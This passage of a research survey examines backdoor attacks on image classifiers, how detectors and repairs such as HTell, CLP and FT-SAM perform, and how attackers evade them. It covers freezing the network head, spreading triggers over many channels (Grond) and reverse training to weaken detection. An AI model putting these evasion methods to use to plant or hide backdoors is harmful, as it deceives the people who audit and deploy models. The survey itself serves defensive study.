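DeBackdoor also used its ordinary patch template to detect c-BaN, an attack whose generator varies the pattern and position of a patch. But Popovic and colleagues did not test it on Input-Aware or ISSBA. Input-Aware would be a much harder test because its training makes the network ignore triggers made for other pictures, and no template with one fixed pattern can imitate triggers that are specific to each picture.

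### Random features instead of pictures

HTell, from Yu and colleagues, needs neither pictures nor a description of the trigger. It examines only the head, the last part of the network, which turns features into class scores. A simple head gives class i the score wᵢ · h + bᵢ, where h is the list of features, wᵢ a list of weights and bᵢ a constant. If a trigger shifts the features by δ, the target class t beats another class j when

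(wₜ − wⱼ) · h + (wₜ − wⱼ) · δ + (bₜ − bⱼ) > 0.

For a triggered ship, the first term is negative when j is "ship", so the other two must outweigh it. Training can do this by enlarging the target's weights or its constant. Either change also tends to widen the range of features that the head assigns to t.

HTell feeds random numbers into the network's head in place of features and averages the probability that the head assigns to each class. If one class's average exceeds a threshold, HTell flags the network as backdoored and identifies that class as the target. In a test with 43 classes, the threshold was 0.081, while an even share would be 0.023.

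HTell detected 99.03% of 4,850 backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 2.11% of 426 clean ones. Yu and colleagues don't report separate rates for patches, WaNet, Input-Aware or ISSBA, only these pooled figures. But the benchmark has ten attacks with roughly 480 networks each, and HTell missed only 47 networks in total. Even if all 47 came from the same attack, HTell would have detected about 90% of that attack's networks.

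FeatureRE detected only 44.0% of the networks in a smaller version of this benchmark, with 11.6% false alarms. A detection appears to count only if the method identifies the right target class, which is stricter than the test in FeatureRE's own paper. The benchmark test also covers many more architectures.

Yu and colleagues call HTell data-free because it needs no images, but they used 85 clean and 485 backdoored networks to set its thresholds. A defender with an unfamiliar architecture would have to train new networks.

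HTell also has a weakness that follows from the formula, because the head does not have to change if the rest of the network learns to produce a larger δ. An attacker can train a clean network, freeze its head and plant the backdoor in the remaining layers. This attack reduced detection to 10.7% on CIFAR-10 and 5.0% on GTSRB, while benign accuracy dropped by less than one percentage point. Feeding the random numbers in one block earlier raised detection to about 90% again, but Yu and colleagues did not test an attacker who also freezes that block.

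### Checking inputs after deployment

SCALE-UP multiplies the pixel values of incoming pictures and does not assume the trigger has a fixed pattern. A warp, for instance, survives the multiplication, because brightening a warped picture gives the same result as warping a brightened one, except where pixels reach their maximum. IBD-PSC, a later detector, scales some of the network's parameters instead of the pixels.

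A test that doesn't assume a fixed pattern can still fail, as SCALE-UP did against Zhu and colleagues' attribute triggers. Popovic and colleagues also rule out SCALE-UP for their setting because it can find a backdoor only after someone submits a triggered picture.

### Do the features have to be separable?

FeatureRE depends on a small group of features that decides the outcome regardless of the others. Wang and colleagues tried to defeat it by adding a training loss that makes the network's response to the trigger features depend on the ordinary ones. Detection accuracy fell from 98% to 65%, where guessing would give 50%. But the added loss also lowered benign accuracy from 94.3% to 87.4% and attack success from nearly 100% to 93.7%.

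Wang and colleagues conclude that a successful backdoor has to produce separable features in the last convolutional layer. A single attempt to avoid this separation, which reduced performance, is weak evidence for such a general claim. The Wasserstein Backdoor made triggered features overlap with clean ones with very little loss of accuracy, although this kind of overlap does not rule out a small group of features that determine the output.

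Detectors that do not look for separate features may be less vulnerable to attacks that hide them. HTell detected all 44 networks backdoored with Adap-Patch, which hides its poisoned samples from clustering methods, and wrongly flagged one of 44 clean networks.

### False alarms and running time

A clean network can contain a trigger that nobody planted. Popovic and colleagues searched clean digit classifiers for patches of up to 10 × 10 pixels on 28 × 28 images. The patches they found clustered in the centre of the image and favoured the digit 8, because a few extra strokes turn many digits into an 8. They argue that any trigger with a high success rate is a vulnerability, even if nobody planted it. A developer deciding whether to trust a supplier would still want to know if the trigger was planted.

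Low false-alarm rates can also mislead when few models have backdoors. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 models are backdoored. At its reported rates, HTell would find 99 of them but also flag about 209 clean models, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be false. BAN raised no false alarms on 60 clean CIFAR-10 networks, but that sample is too small to rule out a true rate of up to about 5%.

Running time limits which methods can scan a large collection of models. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet18, BAN took 56 seconds, BTI-DBF 77 and FeatureRE 298. BAN's advantage grows with the number of classes because it does not repeat its search for each one. With 200 ImageNet classes, BAN needed about 19 minutes, while Xu and colleagues estimate more than 400 hours for FeatureRE. DeBackdoor took 9 to 66 seconds per class on a CIFAR-10 network, depending on the template. UNICORN takes 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse.

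HTell took 13 milliseconds per model on average, so the operator of a large model repository could scan every model with it and run slower methods only on the models it flags. However, HTell would usually miss a backdoor that was trained with the model's head frozen.

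## Can a backdoored model be repaired?

An owner who suspects a backdoor can discard the model or try to remove the backdoor. FeatureRE's repair needs a mask recovered by trigger inversion, and inversion often fails. Pruning and fine-tuning can work without a mask. Pruning deletes parts of the network, and fine-tuning trains it a little further, usually on a small set of clean images. Both are parameter-space defences, which examine or alter the model's weights.

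### Finding the channels that respond to the trigger

Each layer of a convolutional network produces a set of feature maps called channels. Papers on pruning often call a channel a neuron. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, define a channel's trigger-activated change (TAC) as

TAC = average over clean pictures x of ‖c(x) − c(T(x))‖,

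where c(x) is the channel's output for picture x. If the trigger changes a channel's two output values from 1 and 2 to 4 and 6, the distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the distance on a second picture is 7, the TAC over both is 6. Deleting the channels with the highest TAC should weaken the backdoor most.

Computing TAC requires the trigger, so it is a research tool rather than a defence. Zheng and colleagues wanted a substitute that depends only on the weights. They reasoned that a small trigger can change the prediction only if some channels amplify it. The Lipschitz constant measures this amplification as the largest possible ratio of a change in output to the change in input that caused it. For example, a channel that computes 3a + 4b from two inputs has a constant of 5, because moving the inputs by a distance of 1 changes the output by at most 5.

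The exact constant of a channel deep in the network is hard to compute, so the method uses an upper bound, the UCLC (upper bound of the channel Lipschitz constant):

UCLC = largest amplification by the channel itself × largest amplification by each earlier layer.

If two earlier layers amplify changes by at most 2 and 3, the channel above has a UCLC of 5 × 2 × 3 = 30. Its true constant may be lower, because the change that one layer amplifies most may not be the one the next layer amplifies most.

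Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning (CLP) deletes channels with unusually high bounds. All channels in a layer share the factors from earlier layers, so CLP compares only each channel's own amplification. It deletes a channel if its amplification is more than u standard deviations above the layer's average. With an average of 2.0, a standard deviation of 0.3 and u = 3, CLP deletes channels with an amplification above 2.9.

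In a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, the channels with extremely high trigger-activated change (TAC) mostly also had an abnormally high upper bound on the channel Lipschitz constant (UCLC). Channel Lipschitzness-based pruning (CLP) also worked on triggers that vary between images. On CIFAR-10, it reduced attack success to 0.6% for WaNet and 9.9% for Input-Aware. On Tiny-ImageNet, it reduced attack success to 1.6% for WaNet, 8.7% for Input-Aware and 0.4% for ISSBA. Benign accuracy fell by at most about three percentage points in these five cases. CLP uses no images and took 2.9 seconds on an ordinary processor.

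The weak point is the choice of u. Zheng and colleagues used 3 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on Tiny-ImageNet, while the best value for a VGG-16 network was about 9. They found that as u decreases, attack success usually drops before benign accuracy does. A defender with some clean pictures could therefore lower u until accuracy starts to fall, but the defence would then require data.

### Other ways to prune and fine-tune

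Three other pruning methods use clean pictures to choose which neurons to delete. Fine-Pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean pictures, then fine-tunes the remaining network. Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) makes small harmful changes to the neurons' weights and removes the neurons for which these changes affect the output most. BAN's detector relies on the same kind of change. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP) first trains the network to get clean pictures wrong, then trains it to get them right again. Backdoor neurons stay inactive during this recovery because it doesn't need them, and RNP uses that inactivity to identify them.

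Plain fine-tuning continues ordinary training on clean pictures. This may leave the backdoor alone, because clean pictures never activate it and so produce no error to correct. Three methods change the training to get around this:

- **FT-SAM** starts from the observation that backdoor neurons tend to have large weights. It looks for weights at which the loss stays low even after a small harmful change to them, which shrinks the outliers.
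- **I-BAU** alternates between two steps. It searches for a change to the pictures that makes the network misclassify them, then trains the network to classify the changed pictures correctly. The change stands in for the unknown trigger.
- **FST** resets the final layer and rewards the network for moving away from its backdoored state while it relearns the clean task.

### Twelve attacks against nine repairs

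Xu and Koffas compared 12 attacks and 17 defences. Eight of the defences detect backdoors or poisoned samples. The other nine repair the model: the four pruning methods, plain fine-tuning, the three modified versions above, and the repair step of BTI-DBF, which does reconstruct a trigger first. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for nine of the attacks on a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training set poisoned.

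| Attack | Attacker controls | No repair | Four pruning methods, average | Five fine-tuning methods, average | Plain fine-tuning alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Data | 100 | 33.90 | 29.81 | 43.96 |
| Blend | Data | 100 | 39.71 | 62.04 | 99.61 |
| Narcissus | Data | 99.64 | 84.53 | 64.19 | 92.91 |
| Adap-Blend | Data | 99.67 | 66.10 | 33.34 | 98.73 |
| WaNet | Training | 99.37 | 2.59 | 1.55 | 0.99 |
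| Input-Aware | Training | 97.10 | 0.77 | 4.46 | 2.16 |
| BppAttack | Training | 99.93 | 7.39 | 8.08 | 3.40 |
| DFST | Training | 100 | 28.44 | 9.24 | 2.07 |
| SSDT | Training | 90.30 | 1.47 | 1.20 | 0.70 |

WaNet and Input-Aware, which evaded Neural Cleanse in the papers that introduced them, were among the easiest backdoors to remove. Every pruning method reduced the attack success rate to 4.6% or less for WaNet and 1.3% or less for Input-Aware. Pruning lowered benign accuracy by an average of 1.5 percentage points for WaNet and 0.4 for Input-Aware, while fine-tuning lowered it by an average of 3.1 and 2.4 points, respectively.

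For the other attacks, results varied widely by repair method. Blend's success rate averaged 62.04%, but three methods failed completely, leaving it at 99.6% or more, while FT-SAM cut it to 1.7% and I-BAU to 8.8%. BadNets still succeeded 71.7% of the time after Fine-Pruning but only 1.1% after ANP. An owner will probably apply only one method, so the choice matters much more for these attacks. FT-SAM was the most reliable, leaving no attack in the table above 24%.

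Xu and Koffas conjecture that a faint change to the picture works only through prominent neurons, and that a defence can easily find these neurons. The reasoning is the same as for the Lipschitz constant. If the backdoor has to shift a feature by 10, the network must amplify the trigger's effect twofold when the trigger moves the pixels by a distance of 5, and tenfold when it moves them by 1.

To support this, they deleted the neurons with the highest TAC. For each of the ten attacks they tested this way, some cut-off removed the backdoor and kept accuracy high. The backdoors seem to depend on a limited set of neurons, which Adversarial Backdoor Injection, a training method from the same paper, is designed to prevent. But the ten attacks include BadNets and Blend, so the experiment does not explain why WaNet is so much easier to remove than those two.

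Two of the attacks in the table fit the conjecture badly. The Narcissus trigger is faint, yet it survived better than any other. Xu and Koffas suggest that such patterns exploit features of the target class that the network already has. If so, the conjecture would apply only to triggers unrelated to the target class. Input-Aware's trigger, by contrast, is not faint. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) measured how closely triggered CIFAR-10 pictures resemble the originals, on an index that is 1 for identical pictures. Their version of Input-Aware scored 0.01, compared with 0.94 for both WaNet and BadNets.

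Whether the attacker controls training fits the results better than how faint the trigger is. After plain fine-tuning, the five attacks in the table where the attacker controls training had success rates of at most 3.4%. These include DFST, which substantially changes the whole image. All six data-poisoning attacks in the full comparison stayed at 44% or above. One possible reason is that attacks such as WaNet and Input-Aware maintain the backdoor with special training examples or extra loss terms, and it fades when ordinary training resumes without them. Xu and Koffas did not test this explanation.

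### Larger pictures and more classes

The ranking changed when Xu and Koffas tested 200 ImageNet classes and a newer architecture, InceptionNeXt-Small. The figures are again attack success rates in per cent.

| Attack | No repair | FT-SAM | I-BAU | CLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.03 | 2.21 | 26.06 | 64.86 |
| Blend | 95.63 | 0.39 | 30.81 | 23.38 |
| WaNet | 99.97 | 0.66 | 47.27 | 99.78 |
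| Input-Aware | 99.98 | 0.68 | 15.18 | 84.49 |
| BppAttack | 92.74 | 1.05 | 3.21 | 2.34 |

CLP barely weakened WaNet and Input-Aware, and both withstood it better than BadNets did. The same reversal appeared in a milder form on traffic signs with a ResNet18, where CLP left WaNet at 18.1%, Input-Aware at 14.6% and BadNets at 0.5%. This suggests that sample-specific triggers don't always produce conspicuous channels, since CLP should have caught such channels in both cases.

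An unsuitable cut-off may partly explain CLP's failure, since the best u depends on the architecture and Xu and Koffas used the default settings. But a cut-off that was only too lenient would have left the network nearly unchanged, and CLP lowered the WaNet network's benign accuracy from 81.2% to 77.2%. It was therefore deleting useful channels and missing the ones that carried the backdoor. The number of classes is unlikely to be the cause, because CLP removed WaNet from a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. That leaves the architecture and the image size, which changed together in this experiment.

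FT-SAM removed both backdoors. At its default settings, benign accuracy fell to 46.5%, so Xu and Koffas shortened the fine-tuning. A defender could make the same adjustment because they can measure benign accuracy without knowing the trigger.

Loss of accuracy is a more serious problem on the full ImageNet dataset, which has 1,000 classes. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested 16 defences against five attacks, including WaNet. On ImageNet, I-BAU and NAD (Neural Attention Distillation, which fine-tunes a network to match the attention maps of a teacher network) severely reduced clean accuracy on every architecture. They also reviewed 183 defence papers and found that most do not discuss how the defence affects a clean model. An owner who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor needs this information, because the repair may reduce accuracy when there is no backdoor to remove.

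### Relearning a removed backdoor

All these results measure repair by the attack success rate of the original trigger. A low rate could mean that the backdoor is gone, or that the network still contains most of it but no longer responds to that trigger.

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested whether repair removes a backdoor by fine-tuning repaired networks for five epochs on 1,000 pictures, a few of which carried the trigger and the target label. The attack success rate rose again to an average of about 82% in networks repaired with ANP and 85% in those repaired with FST. Clean networks given the same pictures did not learn the backdoor, so the repaired ones must have kept something that made relearning easy.

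The experiment tested BadNets, Blend, ISSBA and an older clean-label attack, so it covers one sample-specific trigger but not WaNet or Input-Aware. An attacker could not normally retrain the owner's model this way, so the test is mainly diagnostic. However, an owner who later fine-tunes the model on contaminated data could revive the backdoor by accident.

For comparison, Min and colleagues repaired some networks by training them on images that contained the real trigger but were correctly labeled. These networks resisted relearning the backdoor. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, average attack success rose only from 1.3% after this repair to 2.2% after the attempt to restore the backdoor.

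To see why, they mixed the weights of the backdoored network, W₀, with those of the repaired one, W₁:

W = (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁.

The mixture is the backdoored network at t = 0 and the repaired one at t = 1. For networks repaired by the usual methods, attack success rose above 20% once the backdoored weights made up more than half of the mixture. For the repair that used the real trigger, it was still at most 2% at the same point. The usual repairs seem to stop soon after the original trigger fails, where a little training can bring the backdoor back.

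Path-Aware Minimization pushes the weights further from those of the backdoored network. It computes each training step at a point between the current network and the backdoored one, using triggers reconstructed by BTI-DBF. After an attempt to restore the backdoor, ISSBA succeeded on 3.3% of images with a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, but on 14.2% with a ResNet-50 and 14.3% on Tiny-ImageNet.

### A direction that other inputs can use

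Abad, Franch and colleagues looked for new inputs that would activate a backdoor without its trigger. They first estimated a backdoor direction d in feature space by subtracting the average features of clean pictures from those of triggered pictures and scaling the result to length 1. For example, if the clean average is (3, 1, 2) and the triggered average is (3, 4, 6), the difference is (0, 3, 4), which has length 5, so d is (0, 0.6, 0.8).

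In a BadNets network, moving the features of 100 clean pictures along the direction d raised the average probability of the target class from 7% to about 90% at 60% of the distance that the trigger normally moves them, and to nearly 100% at the full distance.

Their Feature-Guided Attack then starts from a clean picture and adjusts its pixels to find an altered picture x′ that maximises

−loss(f(x′), t) + β · (features of x′ · d).

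The first term favours the target class, and the second favours features that lie far along d. In the main experiments, no pixel could change by more than 32 brightness levels out of 255. Abad, Franch and colleagues call the results alternative triggers, each made for one picture and one network. Before any repair, these triggers succeeded on at least 92% of CIFAR-10 pictures in networks backdoored with BadNets, Blend, WaNet or Input-Aware.

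The next table shows success rates, in per cent, after two repairs of CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 networks. BAN here means the detector's accompanying repair, which fine-tunes the network while disturbing its weights.

| Attack | Original trigger after BAN | Alternative triggers after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Alternative triggers after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.73 | 80.88 | 8.92 | 63.38 |
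| Blend | 9.44 | 87.48 | 7.86 | 79.11 |
| WaNet | 8.58 | 81.96 | 10.37 | 68.06 |
| Input-Aware | 21.13 | 74.22 | 10.43 | 85.02 |

According to the paper's introduction, alternative triggers succeed more than 90% of the time after defences, but in these results their success rates range from 63% to 87%. The networks were also weaker than those in most other studies. The clean ResNet-18 had an accuracy of only 79%, and WaNet's original trigger worked on 60% of pictures before any repair.

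Abad, Franch and colleagues also gave the defender the original trigger and fine-tuned the networks on triggered pictures with correct labels. This reduced the trigger's success rate to near chance for the other attacks, but did not fully remove the Input-Aware backdoor. They suggest this is because Input-Aware's trigger is sample-specific.

In experiments by Min and colleagues, the same kind of repair worked on ISSBA, reducing the attack's success rate to 0.5% on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. Variation between pictures therefore cannot be the whole explanation. ISSBA's triggers probably share a common trace. The repair may have worked because a network can unlearn that trace from a limited set of examples, whereas Input-Aware's training discourages reliance on one.

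### Are these ordinary adversarial examples?

An attacker who optimises an input for the target class may succeed even on a network without a backdoor, so a working alternative trigger does not by itself prove that a backdoor remains.

The results of Abad, Franch and colleagues do not settle this objection. They ran an ordinary targeted attack, without the term for the backdoor direction, on the backdoored CIFAR-10 networks. With changes of at most 8 brightness levels, it succeeded on 97% to 99% of pictures for BadNets, Blend and WaNet, and on 22% for Input-Aware. With 32 levels, it reached 94% for Input-Aware too. They also checked that the original triggers have no effect on clean networks, but they did not run the optimised attacks on clean networks, which is the comparison needed to test the objection.

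They argue that the Feature-Guided Attack must be using the backdoor because it moves features along the backdoor direction. But moving along this direction also raises the target class's score, and any change that makes the network more likely to assign a picture to the target class may have a component along it. Their definition of the backdoor region does not distinguish such changes from use of the backdoor either, because the region contains all features that the network assigns to the target class, including those of genuine target-class pictures.

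Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) provide a baseline for a similar attack in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*. They add a second pattern to pictures that already carry the original trigger. This pattern is the same for all pictures and changes each pixel by at most 5% of the brightness range. After repair with FT-SAM, adding it raised WaNet's success rate from 1.0% to 95.0% and Input-Aware's from 1.1% to 96.2%.

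From these figures alone, the backdoors seem to have survived almost intact. The table compares the success rates, in per cent, of the same attack on repaired and clean networks, averaged over the attacks and defences tested. In the first pair of columns the attacker knows the network's weights, and in the second the attacker can only submit pictures and read the scores.

| Network and dataset | Clean, weights known | Repaired, weights known | Clean, queries only | Repaired, queries only |
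|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00 | 93.92 | 56.98 | 59.93 |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 68.80 | 85.15 | 43.60 | 51.04 |
| ResNet18, GTSRB | 53.33 | 67.14 | 50.87 | 61.81 |
| ResNet18, Tiny-ImageNet | 39.76 | 71.04 | 14.02 | 40.81 |

On CIFAR-10, where researchers run most of these experiments, the attack worked on 85% of pictures against a ResNet18 that had never had a backdoor, so most of the apparent reactivation there is ordinary adversarial vulnerability. The gap of 31 percentage points on Tiny-ImageNet is much better evidence that part of the backdoor remains. The averages include some networks that were never successfully repaired, but this matters little on the CIFAR-10 ResNet18, because the average for repaired networks would still be 92.2% without Neural Cleanse and NAD, the two defences that often failed there.

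A repair can also make a network harder to fool than a clean one. After repair with I-BAU, the attack succeeded on 21.8% of Input-Aware pictures, compared with 85% for a clean network. I-BAU resembles adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small input changes in general.

Zhu, Liang and Wu also measure how much of the backdoor remains inside the network after repair. Their backdoor existence coefficient compares the activations of trigger-sensitive neurons before and after repair, on a scale where the backdoored network scores 1 and a clean network scores 0. Repaired networks scored high even when the original trigger no longer worked. But a repaired network inherits most of its weights from the backdoored one, so even without a working backdoor, its activations would probably be closer to the backdoored network's than those of a separately trained clean network.

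Min and colleagues trained a generator to add a faint change to each triggered picture that would imitate the effect of relearning the backdoor. At first, the changes also fooled clean networks, as ordinary adversarial examples can. The team then added a penalty for fooling a network repaired with the real trigger, which stood in for a clean one. The resulting changes raised attack success on repaired networks by 66 percentage points on average but had little effect on clean networks or on pictures without the trigger. Ordinary adversarial examples would not depend on the trigger in this way, so this result and the relearning experiment are the best evidence that repairs leave a usable part of the backdoor behind.

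Later defences have not solved the problem. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) tested a reactivation attack against its own pruning method on images of traffic signs. The method was about as vulnerable as FT-SAM, and the attack's success rate was below 50% in only half of the cases.

Repair still makes the attacker's task harder. Before repair, the original WaNet trigger works on any picture without access to the deployed model. The query-only attack by Zhu, Liang and Wu allowed up to 10,000 queries per picture, and on the CIFAR-10 ResNet18 it fooled repaired networks only three percentage points more often than clean ones.

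## Which methods for surviving defences carry over from patch triggers?

Most detectors and repairs depend on a backdoored network responding strongly to its trigger, through a few prominent channels and on nearly every triggered image. Attackers can try to remove these signs. Adversarial Backdoor Injection spreads the response over more channels during training. Reverse training weakens the response, so the trigger works on fewer images. The Density-aware Sample-specific Attack (DSA) redesigns the trigger so that triggered images lie far from the clean ones a defender would use for repair. DSA evaded Neural Cleanse and STRIP in its paper's tests.

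Adversarial Backdoor Injection and reverse training don't depend on what the trigger looks like, so an attacker can apply them to a warp as easily as to a patch, though they may be less effective at helping a warp survive defences.

| | Adversarial Backdoor Injection | Reverse training | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it changes | Weights, throughout training | The trigger's effect, after training | The trigger |
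| What the attacker controls | All of training | All of training | Some training data |
| Sample-specific triggers tested | WaNet, Input-Aware, BppAttack | WaNet, LIRA | Its own |
| Defence tested with those triggers | One pruning method | One detector | Fine-tuning, pruning and detection |

### Spreading the backdoor over many channels

Xu, Koffas and colleagues compared 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 and found that each failed against at least one repair method. They attributed this to the few channels that respond most to the trigger, and designed Adversarial Backdoor Injection to prevent such channels from forming. During training, the method repeatedly finds channels that amplify their input unusually strongly, a criterion borrowed from the pruning method CLP, and replaces their weights with the layer's average. If the backdoor becomes concentrated in one prominent channel again, the next round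 replaces that channel's weights too, so the backdoor gradually spreads across many ordinary-looking channels.

The same team built an attack called Grond around this method. Its trigger, like that of Narcissus, is a single faint pattern that pushes any picture towards the target class. The poisoned pictures keep their correct labels. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, Grond succeeded on 98.0% of triggered pictures before repair and on at least 80% after each of the nine repairs. FT-SAM, the most reliable repair against the other attacks, also worked best against Grond, but left a success rate of 80.1%. After FT-SAM, the rate was 95.1% on 200 ImageNet classes and 71.8% on traffic signs.

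A pattern designed to push pictures towards the target class might also fool a network that has no backdoor. Xu, Koffas and colleagues do not report Grond's success on clean networks, but they did train InceptionNeXt networks with Grond's trigger, both with and without Adversarial Backdoor Injection. With it, the attack still succeeded 92.0% of the time after FT-SAM. Without it, FT-SAM cut the success rate from 96.8% to 2.4%. Since the pattern rarely fooled that repaired network, ordinary vulnerability to the pattern probably explains little of the 92.0%.

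Grond also resisted a defender who knows the real trigger. Deleting the channels that respond most to the trigger had removed ten other backdoors, but with Grond it damaged the network's accuracy on clean inputs. Among the detectors, Neural Cleanse flagged 5 of 20 Grond networks, BTI-DBF flagged 3, and FeatureRE and UNICORN flagged none. The comparison did not include BAN, an earlier detector from the same group.

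On a DenseNet121 network, FT-SAM reduced the attack's success rate to between 17% and 24%. Tajalli and colleagues, two of whom also worked on Grond, tested the attack without any repair and measured success rates of 92.9% on CIFAR-10, but only 58.7% on CIFAR-100 and 60.2% on Imagenette.

### Which attacks gain from it?

Xu, Koffas and colleagues added Adversarial Backdoor Injection to other attacks and tested the backdoored networks against the pruning method ANP. BadNets, Blend, Narcissus, Adap-Blend and AdvDoor (an older attack that uses adversarial noise as its trigger) survived much better than they did without it. WaNet, Input-Aware and BppAttack improved only slightly.

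These three attacks had about as much room to improve as the others, despite their small gains. Without Adversarial Backdoor Injection, ANP had reduced the success rates of BadNets, Blend, WaNet, Input-Aware and BppAttack to 3% or less.

Xu, Koffas and colleagues again suggest that faint triggers depend on prominent features. This fits WaNet and BppAttack better than Input-Aware, whose patterns are easy to see.

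The attacks that gained most all use a fixed pattern or variants of one, while those that gained least all change each picture differently. A changing trigger may require a more elaborate detector in the network, and repeatedly flattening channels could prevent one from forming. But WaNet, Input-Aware and BppAttack also rely on special training examples or extra loss terms, which could interact badly with the repeated resets. A test with ISSBA would help separate these explanations, because its trigger varies between pictures and it needs only ordinary training on poisoned data.

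### One pattern for all pictures, or one for each

Grond uses a fixed trigger. To see how much this matters, Xu, Koffas and colleagues replaced it with either noise optimised separately for each picture or random noise. No trigger could change a pixel by more than 8 brightness levels. The table gives percentage attack success rates for a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10.

| Trigger | No repair | After CLP | After FT-SAM |
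|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1.28 | 0.97 | 1.84 |
| Noise optimised for each picture | 69.33 | 46.63 | 24.56 |
| One optimised pattern for all pictures | 98.04 | 87.89 | 80.07 |

The per-image noise had a lower success rate than the universal pattern to begin with, and it kept only about 35% of that rate after FT-SAM, while the universal pattern kept about 82% of its own. The lower initial rate fits the finding that networks learn varying triggers less easily when the labels are correct. The larger loss could have the same cause, since a backdoor that the network has barely learned may be easy to remove whatever its trigger looks like. Testing the effect of variation alone would require strengthening the per-image noise until both triggers worked equally well before repair.

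The role of the labels is less clear. Xu, Koffas and colleagues also ran Grond with false labels, which most sample-specific triggers need. Its success rate was 100% before repair. After repair with FT-SAM, it was 0% with 5% of the training set poisoned, 47.0% with 1% and 99.0% with 0.5%. They conclude that false labels make the backdoor less robust. But with 0.5% poisoned, the success rate after repair was higher with false labels than with correct ones (76.9%), so the results are too erratic to support a general rule.

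An attacker who controls only the data cannot flatten channels during training. Xu, Koffas and colleagues tried to get a similar effect by adding triggered pictures from other classes with their correct labels, much as the TaCT and Adap attacks do. The best version had a success rate of 90.8% before repair, but CLP reduced the rate to less than 6% for every version.

A victim who has the training set can also search it for Grond's poisoned pictures. Confusion Training mixes in clean pictures with random labels, so that the network stops recognising ordinary objects but still learns the trigger. Any pictures it still classifies as labelled are then suspicious. This method found 2,499 of 2,500 poisoned pictures at a 5% poisoning rate, but at 2.5% it found only 115 of 1,250 and wrongly flagged 7,220 clean ones. Xu, Koffas and colleagues explain that Grond's trigger resembles ordinary features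 of the target class, so the random labels disrupt the trigger too.

### Lowering the success rate on purpose

Detectors usually look for a trigger that works on almost every picture. As Riaz and Yu (2026) point out in *Low-ASR Backdoors*, an attacker can use one that works less often. Their method, reverse training, starts from an ordinary backdoored network and replaces the training pairs (T(x), t) with (T(x), y), so the same triggered pictures now have their correct labels. Training continues until the attack success rate falls below a chosen limit but remains above zero.

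Reverse training is almost the same procedure as the repair with the real trigger that Min and colleagues tested. Networks repaired this way hardly relearned the backdoor, so reverse training could remove it completely if it ran long enough. How much of the backdoor remains depends on when the attacker stops. Riaz and Yu plot the falling success rate but give no figure for the limit or the final rate.

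They tested patch and blended triggers against Neural Cleanse, STRIP, DeBackdoor and FreeEagle. FreeEagle constructs typical features for each class and checks whether they lean towards one class. All four detectors caught the original backdoors and missed the weakened ones. FreeEagle reports a backdoor when its anomaly score is above 1, and on CIFAR-10 the score fell from 2.51 for the original backdoor to 0.22 for the weakened one.

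These failures occur largely because Neural Cleanse and DeBackdoor both search for a trigger that works on most pictures, and they have little to find if none exists. This reasoning does not depend on the trigger's form, so we expect reverse training to carry over to other triggers.

The method carries over to LIRA, where DeBackdoor's score for the target class fell from 97.7% to 11.7% on CIFAR-10, from 92.3% to 18.9% on MNIST and from 99.9% to 2.0% on traffic signs. In the weakened CIFAR-10 network, several other classes scored higher than the target.

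The WaNet result is less convincing. Riaz and Yu list the weakened traffic-sign network as missed, and the score for class 0, apparently the target, fell from almost 100% to 37.9%. But four other classes scored above 93%, and a defender, who doesn't know the target class, would look at the highest score. In the same paper, Riaz and Yu count a CIFAR-10 network with a score of 91% as detected. By that standard, DeBackdoor should have flagged this network too, although for the wrong class.

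Riaz and Yu did not test the other three detectors on WaNet or LIRA, or any detector on Input-Aware or ISSBA. Input-Aware would be an interesting case because Abad, Franch and colleagues found that fine-tuning on correctly labelled triggered pictures, the same treatment as reverse training, did not fully remove its backdoor.

### Is a backdoor that rarely fires still a threat?

Riaz and Yu argue that a trigger can be useful even if it works on only one picture in twenty. An attacker who supplied the model still has a copy, so they can try many triggered pictures in private and submit only one that works, while the defender has to find evidence of a backdoor without knowing the trigger.

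If the trigger works on 5% of pictures, the chance that it fails on all of n independently chosen pictures is (1 − 0.05)ⁿ. With 59 pictures, this is just under 5%, so the attacker has a 95% chance of finding at least one on which it works. *Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (2026), which studies backdoors that stay inactive for a period in pre-trained models, applies the same formula to a defender's probes. If each probe has a 0.1% chance of activating the backdoor, the defender needs about 3,000 probes for a 95% chance of activating it at least once.

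The attacker's advantage depends on being able to choose the picture. An attacker can try any of a hundred selfies to get past a face-recognition system, but may not have that choice if they want a particular stop sign misread.

An attack also counts as a backdoor only if it succeeds more often than a clean network's ordinary mistakes would allow. A clean classifier with 94% accuracy on ten classes gets 6% of pictures wrong. If it spreads those errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, it assigns about 0.7% of pictures from other classes to any given target. An attacker with a copy of a clean model could find these misclassified pictures too. A 5% success rate would therefore be a real advantage over a clean network, but a 1% rate would be hardly any. Without the final success rates, readers cannot tell which is true of Riaz and Yu's networks.

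Further evidence that the backdoor remains useful comes from triggered pictures that did not activate it after it was weakened. Adjusting their pixels step by step towards the target class took about two steps on average, compared with about 30 for clean pictures on a clean network.

The gap is large, but the comparison changes both the picture and the network. Riaz and Yu do not report the number of steps for triggered pictures on a clean network, or for clean pictures on the weakened one. The trigger alone might bring a picture closer to the target class, especially with LIRA, whose noise is designed to do so. An attacker who already has a copy of the network would also have little trouble running 30 steps. Zhu and colleagues showed experimentally that small optimised changes can often fool networks that never had a backdoor.

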